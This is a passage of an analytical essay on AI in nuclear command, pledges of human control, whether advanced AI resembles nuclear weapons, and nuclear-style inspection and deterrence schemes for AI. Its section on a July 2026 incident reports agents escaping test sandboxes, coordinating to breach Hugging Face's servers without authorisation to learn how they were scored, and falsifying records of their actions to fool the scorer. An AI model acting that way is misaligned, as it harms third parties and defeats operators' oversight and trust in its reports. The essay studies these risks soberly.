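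The Chinese account is more general. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). They may be able to work out the details through the channel for AI incidents and the improved crisis communication between their militaries that they had agreed to in September (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

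### The other nuclear-armed states

Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, stated India's position at the United Nations on 19 October 2026. He said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" and that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions," according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

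According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged "in some form" to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France, China, India, Russia and Pakistan. However, Su and colleagues found in 2025 that Russia had taken no clear official position on AI in its nuclear forces. A government can insist that its president decides on nuclear use without ruling out any particular software.

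The two states missing from the count are Israel and North Korea. Israel has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons, and could hardly promise to keep them under human control without doing so. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces is close to the opposite of a pledge, since it calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not specify whether officers or machines would carry out the strike. If officers would do so under standing orders, the arrangement resembles delegated authority more than a doomsday machine.

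| Pledge | Covers the decision to launch | Covers the information behind it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | No |
| India, 2026 | Yes | No |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | Yes, if nuclear use counts as a major military action | Unclear |

All of these pledges would stop a machine from launching with no person involved, but none guarantees the person a minimum time to decide, a second source of information or training in how the software fails, and none protects an officer who refuses. The president with four minutes and one option would satisfy every pledge in the table except perhaps the one from 2022, which would depend on whether the people who prepared his briefing had done more than pass on the software's output.

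### The Shenzhen declaration and the United Nations

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Three of its four points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined oil and limits on the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

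That dialogue could cover AI, but the leaders set no date for it. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The understanding on human involvement in military AI is therefore between the United States and China, and does not include Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal.

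The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. A year later it adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which deals specifically with nuclear command systems and demands human control and oversight until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so the demand has political weight at most.

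The United Nations counted 118 votes for the resolution, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear weapon state either voted against the resolution or abstained, which means that China abstained. The committee vote on 6 November 2025 was 115 to 8, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

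The United States, Britain and France voted against a UN resolution on human control of nuclear weapons three years after promising such control, probably because they objected to other parts of the text. The resolution opens by describing the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, and it would make their command systems a subject for the whole United Nations. Even so, the votes suggest that these governments would rather promise control on their own terms than accept a common standard. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* attributes the resolution's limited effect to great-power rivalry and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

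The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, where most of the world's governments discuss nuclear weapons about every five years, might have produced such a standard. But the 2026 conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it left no agreed final document that could have included a commitment on AI.

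### Firebreaks and fail-safe reviews

*AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a feature published in *Arms Control Today* in November 2026, calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. In September 2026, Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) listed possible measures, starting with a commitment, ideally binding, to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

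He also wants governments to discuss automated "firebreaks," which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. For example, a program for planning conventional strikes could require a senior officer's approval before assigning any target on a protected list. If the list included an enemy's early-warning radars, a young officer looking for air defenses to destroy could not accidentally disable the enemy's missile warning.

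Making the list of protected sites is the hard part, because the attacker may not know which bunkers and radars serve the enemy's nuclear forces, and the enemy has good reason not to say. An enemy that did identify them might be tempted to put conventional weapons beside them. India and Pakistan offer a partial precedent. Under an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, including in years when their troops were fighting. Those lists cover facilities such as reactors, but a list of command posts would be much more sensitive.

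In a fail-safe review, a government searches its own nuclear system for ways a fault, a hacker or a rogue insider could cause a launch, and fixes what it finds. It can do this without an enemy's cooperation. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Shanahan wants similar studies to also cover the ordinary sensors, weapons and networks that influence nuclear command, and to include people who try to make the systems fail. He thinks exercises and wargames are essential but cannot reproduce the complexity of a real crisis.

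Such a review could have caught the June 1980 fault at NORAD, where nobody could see what the center was sending to the other command posts. The review would be less reliable for machine learning, because reviewers could test a system only in situations that somebody had thought of.

### Limits on high-risk models

Governments could also keep the least predictable kinds of AI out of nuclear work. Shanahan considers today's large language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He is more worried about AI agents, programs that can take a series of actions across several computer systems without asking a person each time. He thinks that if militaries ever use agents near nuclear command, people must first set clear limits on what they may do. He warns that enforcing a ban on certain actions will be much harder than directing an agent toward a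 task.

It is easier to limit an agent's access than its behavior. An agent that can read satellite reports but has no connection to the system that sends orders cannot send an order, whatever it tries. It could still mislead the people who read its summaries of those reports.

Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states work out together which attributes of AI systems they find destabilizing. That seems more promising than a list of banned products, which would soon be out of date. The United States and China might agree, for instance, that no program should raise the alert level of nuclear forces by itself. Such a rule would cover both an old rule-based program and a new model that neither government has seen.

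### More time to decide

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter a nuclear attack. This measure would do more for human control than any other on his list, though it has little to do with AI. India has sponsored a UN resolution since 1998 that draws attention to the danger of weapons on hair-trigger alert.

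Under launch on warning, a president who learns of a missile attack when the warheads are 20 minutes away has to decide before they arrive. If he plans to wait until after the first explosions, he gains perhaps 15 minutes and much better evidence, since none of the false alarms between 1960 and 1995 involved a nuclear explosion. If he plans to ride out the attack, he may have hours or days.

The objection to waiting is that a country could lose its silo missiles. The United States could accept that loss because its submarines could still retaliate. Russia would risk more because it keeps a large share of its strategic warheads on intercontinental missiles, about 45 percent in 2023 based on CSIS figures, though some of those missiles are on mobile launchers.

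The United States could announce now, without waiting for Russia, that it will not launch on warning. This would work even if an enemy did not believe it, because it would mainly help the president, who would know that he could wait. It would also remove some of the deliberate vagueness that makes a surprise attack on American silos hard to plan.

### Whether anyone can check

A skeptic could object that nobody can verify a promise of human control. The decisive evidence would be software inside highly secret facilities, and even an inspector who read every line could not stop the owner from replacing it the next day. Kimball acknowledges that there are no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms, and that nuclear-armed states have not held sustained discussions about how each will apply the principle.

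This objection is serious, but it is weakest for a fully automatic launch system, the kind people fear most. To frighten its enemies with such a system, a government would have to reveal that it had broken its pledge not to let a machine launch, though it could keep a backup like Perimeter secret. Because leaders also have their own reasons not to give up a power that only they hold, the pledge is largely self-enforcing.

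Limits on decision support are much harder to enforce. A government gains from better and faster analysis even if no one else knows about it, and an outsider cannot tell whether a general read the raw data or only the summary. Physical measures are easier to observe. If a country stores its warheads away from its missiles, as China did for decades, it cannot launch within minutes, whatever software it runs. An enemy may be able to see trucks and storage sites from space, although it could not be certain that every warhead was in storage.

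Kimball also proposes regular reports by military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations, as well as independent audits. An audit could measure human control directly. If auditors planted 60 false warnings in training exercises and the officers caught all of them, the auditors could be 95 percent confident that officers in those conditions missed fewer than 5 percent of false warnings. This would be a best-case estimate, because officers under real attack would be more frightened.

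Planting false warnings can be dangerous because a simulated attack can reach live screens, as happened at NORAD in November 1979. Auditors would therefore have to use separate equipment. Governments would also be reluctant to share the results, since an enemy who learned that officers accept one false warning in five would know how to deceive them. Each government would probably have to conduct its first audits itself, in secret. These audits would do little to reassure Beijing or Moscow, but Washington would still learn whether its own officers were in control.

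### When the danger is the person

Human control protects against a machine's mistake, but not against a leader who has plenty of time and accurate information and still orders a strike that nobody should order. In the United States, a president can order such a strike without anyone's agreement. The pledges might even seem to endorse this arrangement, because a launch on one person's whim is entirely under human control.

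Requiring a second person's consent to a launch would reduce the risk of a wrongful strike if that person were willing to refuse. Suppose a leader would wrongly order a nuclear strike in one severe crisis out of a hundred. An official who blocked half of those orders would cut the chance of a wrongful strike to one in two hundred, while a loyal appointee who blocked one in ten would hardly change it. The official might also block a justified retaliation, but like a bunker crew's hesitation, that possibility would usually weaken deterrence very little.

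Software could also block a launch order when no sensor had detected an attack, which would stop a president from starting a nuclear war in a rage. This would technically reduce human control, but a machine that can only block a launch cannot start a war by mistake. Whether a machine can start a launch or only block one therefore matters more than whether it has any power over the launch. Few governments would accept such a machine, though, because it could prevent a legitimate retaliation, especially if the attack had destroyed the sensors, and an enemy that learned how to trigger it could disarm the country.

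Shanahan agrees that humans "are and will forever remain highly fallible," but denies that this makes AI the right answer. He thinks machines cannot replicate human reasoning, common sense or moral judgment. That claim is too sweeping a basis for requiring a person to approve a launch, because it would no longer hold if machines improved enough. A better reason is that a person with separate information can catch errors that two programs would share, even if the software makes fewer mistakes overall.

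## Whether advanced AI is a hazard of the same kind

Two destroyed cities proved what nuclear weapons can do to people who have no say in their use. No AI system has caused anything comparable. Anyone who extends the hostage argument to AI therefore has to rely on forecasts, on comparisons with other technologies and on a few accidents that did little damage. The extended argument makes three claims:

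1. Advanced AI could devastate people who have no say in building it.
2. Building it leaves a continuing chance of such a disaster.
3. No developer can remove that chance alone.

"Advanced AI" here means systems that match or surpass skilled people at most intellectual work.

The people at risk are bystanders, not hostages, because a company that trains a model isn't threatening them to get something from somebody else. This also changes the second claim. A nuclear-armed state needs its rivals to believe it might use its weapons, so it cannot remove that chance completely without losing its deterrent. An AI company gains nothing from the chance of a disaster and, if it knew how, could eliminate it and still have its product.

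### The case for the likeness

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which shows that some people inside the industry share the worry. The statement does not give a probability or explain how the extinction would happen.

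The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls unseen from an urn. Most balls have been beneficial or mixed, but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example is "easy nukes," bombs that anyone could make in a kitchen from common materials. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce, but physicists in the 1930s could not have known this. If bombs had been easy to make, some angry or deranged person would soon have destroyed a city, and other people would have done the same.

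The danger comes from the number of people who have the technology. Suppose each holder has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that somebody uses it is about nine in a million with nine holders and 63 percent with a million. Software is easy to copy, so a model that could help its user kill millions might spread from a few holders to very many. Bostrom's hypothesis is that a black ball might exist and that people might not recognize it before drawing it, but this does not establish that AI is one.

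Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a sufficiently capable AI would be a hazard of the same kind as nuclear weapons. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behavior scores well in training, rather than writing its aims into it, so what it will pursue in new situations remains open. They argue that a system far more capable than people would take resources and resist interference, because both are useful for almost any aim. Humanity would die as a side effect, leaving nobody to learn from the failure and try again.

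The most doubtful step in the argument is from imperfect aims to deadly ones. Developers already shape their models' behavior imperfectly, yet the models mostly do what users ask. A more capable system might go wrong in annoying or expensive ways without being lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that small errors in a system's aims matter more as its power grows. That is plausible, but nobody can test it directly on a system that does not exist.

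Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, draws a less drastic conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company that July without being asked to. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

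Even that forecast describes a severe economic disaster, which would be far less destructive than nuclear war. The largest war in Xia and colleagues' study kills 360 million people before the famine begins. Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing as AI improves, so his argument that AI is a hazard similar to nuclear weapons depends on that trend continuing.

### The case against it

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society but reject treating it as a separate species with a will of its own. In their view, businesses and governments take decades to reorganize around a new technology, which leaves time to notice and correct problems. According to summaries of the paper, they favor controls such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and giving each program only the access it needs.

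Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual changes in employment or medicine. It offers less protection against an accident inside an AI company, where staff can use a new model on the day they finish training it. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) object to the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, arguing that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, lacks a scarce ingredient that governments could control, and gains strategic value gradually. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

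| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle to getting it | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Chips and expertise to train a model, but little to copy one |
| Owners | Nine states | Mainly companies |
| Path to disaster | A decision or error lasting minutes | One failure, or many small ones over years |
| Normal condition | Waits for an order | Acts constantly |
| Benefit to its owner | Deterrence and status | Revenue, research, medicine and military uses |

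Computing power is the closest thing AI has to uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. This concentration makes chips easier to restrict, but Horowitz and Kahn argue that smugglers already get restricted chips into China, that Chinese firms will eventually catch up and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Training a model as good as the best ones is hard for now, but a trained model is a file that can be copied.

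This is a strong objection to controlling AI as governments control uranium, but it does not show that AI is less dangerous. If a model could help its user kill millions, the situation would be worse if anyone could copy it, and the claim that no developer can remove the risk alone would be stronger.

Company ownership of AI has mixed effects on the danger. AI companies have customers, investors and rivals who encourage them to move quickly, whereas no government earns money by building another warhead. But a government can fine a company, search its offices or order it to stop, and nobody has that kind of authority over a nuclear-armed state.

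Horowitz and Kahn say that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, crude weapon has enormous effects on international politics, whereas the value of AI depends on how good it is. They concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on that possibility, so the dispute over the nuclear comparison is largely about whether such a system is coming.

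AI agents act all day, so they have many more chances to go wrong than a warhead that can sit in a silo for thirty years without doing anything. Engineers can study the agents' mistakes, and AI companies can count how often their agents break rules, whereas researchers who study nuclear false alarms have no mistaken launches to count. Counting broken rules helps only if small failures resemble large ones, and a more capable model may fail in ways that earlier models could not.

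The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and advanced AI is AI's benefits. A state can dismantle its warheads without losing any medicines. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Slowing AI could therefore delay cures and lead to more deaths.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths. If the delay also cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 82 million living people on average, so it would be worthwhile. A cut of a tenth of a point would save about 8 million, too few to justify the delay. All these inputs are guesses, and the calculation leaves out future generations. People who agree about AI's benefits can still disagree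 about a delay because they expect it to reduce the risk by different amounts.

### A calculation before the first test

In the summer of 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb met in Berkeley, and Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His question was much like the one people now ask about AI. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen, until the reaction had spread around the world.

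Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. In August 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller argument in a report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Where quantities were uncertain, they chose values that made ignition easier, and the losses still exceeded the gains.

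A reaction like this dies out if it returns less energy than it loses. Suppose each round of fusion produced 60 percent as much energy as the round before. A first round of 100 units would be followed by rounds of 60, 36 and about 22, and soon by almost nothing. At 101 percent, each round would be larger than the last. The physicists therefore only needed to show that the ratio of each round's energy to the previous round's stayed below one, without predicting the whole explosion.

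They were right, but they admitted that their argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations." Scientists can also leave something out of a calculation, as American weapon designers did in 1954. They expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

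When the calculated risk is tiny, most of the real risk may come from mistakes in the calculation. Suppose physicists put the chance of disaster at one in a million, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and in those cases the chance of disaster is one in ten. The total risk is about 101 in a million, roughly a hundred times the physicists' estimate. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about particle colliders in "Probing the Improbable" (2010).

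AI developers are in a weaker position than the physicists of 1942. They have no equation that relates a model's size to its aims, and no single ratio that has to stay below one. They rely mostly on tests, which cover only the situations they thought of. Unlike the nitrogen in the physicists' calculations, a model can also reason about the test itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and may behave differently when it is being watched.

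The two cases are more alike in who got to decide. During a war, a few scientists and officials secretly judged that the risk to everyone on Earth was acceptable. AI companies discuss their risks more openly, but most of the people who would bear those risks still have no vote on whether a company trains its next model.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag," as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, computers that were supposed to isolate them from one another and the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do.

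Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to exchange messages through a shared service for downloading software, then used the same service to reach the internet.

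Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research studied the episode at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored.

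Most of the agents already had a way to work out the flag, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. The agents broke into a company to get around this check, which OpenAI had never switched on, and their scores did not improve.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day, eleven or twelve days after the agents reached the internet.

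Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team observed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating this way, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI staff underestimated a real alarm, whereas NORAD officers in 1980 correctly dismissed a false one.

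The incident is good evidence that AI agents can escape their operators' control for a time. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and some joined the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorized. One hesitated to harm real systems until another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. At least 7 percent of the agents whose records the investigators examined also falsified part of the record of their actions. The investigators found that these agents did so to fool the automated scorer, not people.

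It also lends some support to Yudkowsky and Soares. OpenAI wanted agents that solved hard problems, but training apparently produced agents that pursued a passing score by means it did not want. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded increasingly complex cheating.

The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. OpenAI says no customer data was affected, and Amodei himself calls the economic damage minimal. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." The agents also got in one another's way, and OpenAI could end their activity by stopping its own test runs. A system that had copied itself to computers around the world would be much harder to stop.

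The published records from July cannot settle whether the agents would have done something worse. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have been willing to cause more severe harm in other circumstances, or whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern. An agent that will steal data to improve a test score might or might not be willing to shut down a hospital for the same purpose.

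OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. But companies have to turn some safeguards off to test what a model can do, so the opportunity for such an attack will return with each new model. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and added that it might be the last such warning.

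### What one developer can do alone

After the breach, OpenAI locked away the model most responsible and delayed some of its largest training runs. In September, Amodei proposed three steps for the industry: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

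The governments were less receptive. According to the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins," and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to secure it against theft and improve its alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it to make later models more capable. The Straits Times'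 *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that this wait could grow longer.

If one company delays releasing a model, the world gains at most as much time as that company's lead. If Anthropic were three weeks ahead of everyone else and waited six, a rival would reach the same capability after three. The delay would still make Anthropic's own model safer if Anthropic used the time well, but it wouldn't make the rival's model safer.

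Outsiders also cannot easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, before the company sold shares to the public. The author accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement to investors would be legally risky, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule.

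In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks careful training, inspecting a model's inner workings and being willing to hold models back can make the risk very small. He is right that the risk is not fixed, but it could also rise. Suppose the first of ten models carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. The total chance across all ten is about 0.2 percent if the chance halves with each new model, and about 72 percent if it doubles.

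The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is more worried than Amodei, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, but never argues, that AI can be built safely. The criticism is fair. The physicists of the 1940s circulated their reasoning within their laboratory, where colleagues could look for mistakes, and the conclusion "very small" needs the same scrutiny. Mowshowitz also thinks the evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised.

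Amodei considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is large enough to make this less of a worry, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would support one, he and his critics disagree mainly about whether other countries would comply; otherwise, they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

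The third claim is therefore true of companies, but less clearly true of governments. As of late 2026 the two leading developers are both American, so while that lead lasts, the US government could slow the most advanced work by law without any other country's agreement. No government could do as much about nuclear war alone. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one.

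Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Much like South Africa after 1991, it would then have removed its own contribution to the danger, but its staff would still be exposed to whatever other developers built.

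## Deterrence, inspection and treaties for AI on the nuclear model

If no single company can remove the risk of advanced AI, governments might have to do it together. They have tried to contain nuclear weapons through international ownership, inspections and threats against one another, and people have proposed a version of each for AI.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that no country should own the means to make an atomic bomb. They thought inspections would not be enough, so they wanted a United Nations agency to own the world's uranium mines and refineries and do all the dangerous work itself (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The agency would spread its plants among many countries so that none would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

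The financier Bernard Baruch presented the official American version on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Baruch had made the scheme harsher. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment," possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The scheme would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process.

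Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Every country would destroy its atomic bombs within three months, though only the United States had any at the time. The veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators. In December Baruch's plan got ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

The Baruch Plan failed largely because of the order of its steps. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that Moscow could bargain only with what the Americans didn't know about its research and its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to disclose both before the United States gave up anything. If Washington then quit, it would keep its bombs and know where the Soviet facilities were. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to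 threaten the Soviet Union's survival, because the Americans could have used the locations of its atomic plants to target them.

Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to accept such risks. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking in Washington would probably not have saved international control. The evidence about Stalin supports this conclusion, though they acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

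An AI treaty would face the same problem with the order of steps. If China had to declare all its advanced chips, including smuggled ones, while American companies kept training better models, Beijing could make the same complaint Wallace did.

### What inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is a weaker successor to the agency that the Americans proposed in 1946. The forum essay *you need to know about the baruch plan*, which draws lessons for AI, calls the agency's work "partial measures." Governments, rather than the agency, keep the mines and reactors. They declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations.

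Inspectors check nuclear material much as auditors check accounts. They take the amount a plant had at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what is there now. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 percent could lose enough for ten bombs without inspectors detecting the loss from its records. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, and they wipe surfaces to collect particles that show how highly enriched the plant's uranium is.

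Inspectors can miss what a government does not declare. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared reactors. Many countries have since agreed to let inspectors visit other sites at short notice.

For AI, inspectors would have to count computing power, because they can count chips but not ideas.

| Question | Nuclear material | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
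| How much is there? | Weigh and sample uranium and plutonium | Count advanced chips as they leave the factory |
| Has any gone missing? | Seals, cameras and audits | A register of chips and visits to data centers |
| What is it for? | Particles show how far uranium has been enriched | Records show what the chips computed |
| How much is too much? | About 8 kilograms of plutonium | An amount that shrinks as algorithms improve |
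| How long is there to react? | Usually weeks or more to build a bomb | Until training ends and someone copies the model |

Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second. A hundred thousand chips would reach the limit in 29 days. If a country owns 10 million chips and inspectors can account for 99 percent of them, the remaining 100,000 are enough for a banned run in a month.

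With a gap of that size, inspectors would need to check only 300 chips picked at random from the register to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But they would not know where the missing chip was or whether someone had thrown it away, and they would never check a chip that was not on the register. A hidden data center with 100,000 chips would use roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, so satellites and electricity records might reveal it. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would be harder to spot.

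Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing, since a company can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the training to check whether the record matched the snapshots. In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six ways to verify an AI agreement, including monitoring devices attached to chips and programs for whistleblowers. They cautioned that engineers had yet to build or properly test much of the technology.

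These methods might ease the conflict that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. A chip can report a short code computed from a model, which lets inspectors recognize the model later without seeing it now. But inspectors would still learn where a country keeps its computing power.

The treaty limit would have to keep falling to stay meaningful. If developers halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, 12,500 chips could do the work of 100,000 after three years, and smaller hidden sites would start to matter.

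Nuclear inspections also largely exempt the countries that would matter most for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons, and they voluntarily open only some of their civilian plants to inspectors. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, would have to accept much more inspection of their AI than either does in the nuclear field.

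### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists expect threats to work where inspection might not. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published "Superintelligence Strategy." They argued that no great power would sit still while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance, or lost control of what it was building. It would sabotage the project, and a rival who expected this would hold back. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It depends on four premises:

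1. A government can see a rival's bid for dominance coming.
2. It can sabotage that bid.
3. Both sides know this.
4. The threat restrains them without starting a war.

Large data centers are hard to hide, and spies can read a company's messages. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that reliable observation is harder than the three men admit. Satellite images can help analysts estimate how many chips a building holds, but not how capable the model inside has become. OpenAI was slow to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence agency would have to make such connections faster from outside the company.

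Suppose one large AI project in twenty would give its owner dominance, and an agency recognizes such a project 80 percent of the time but wrongly suspects 20 percent of the others. On average it would suspect 4.6 of the twenty, and only about 17 percent of its suspicions would be right.

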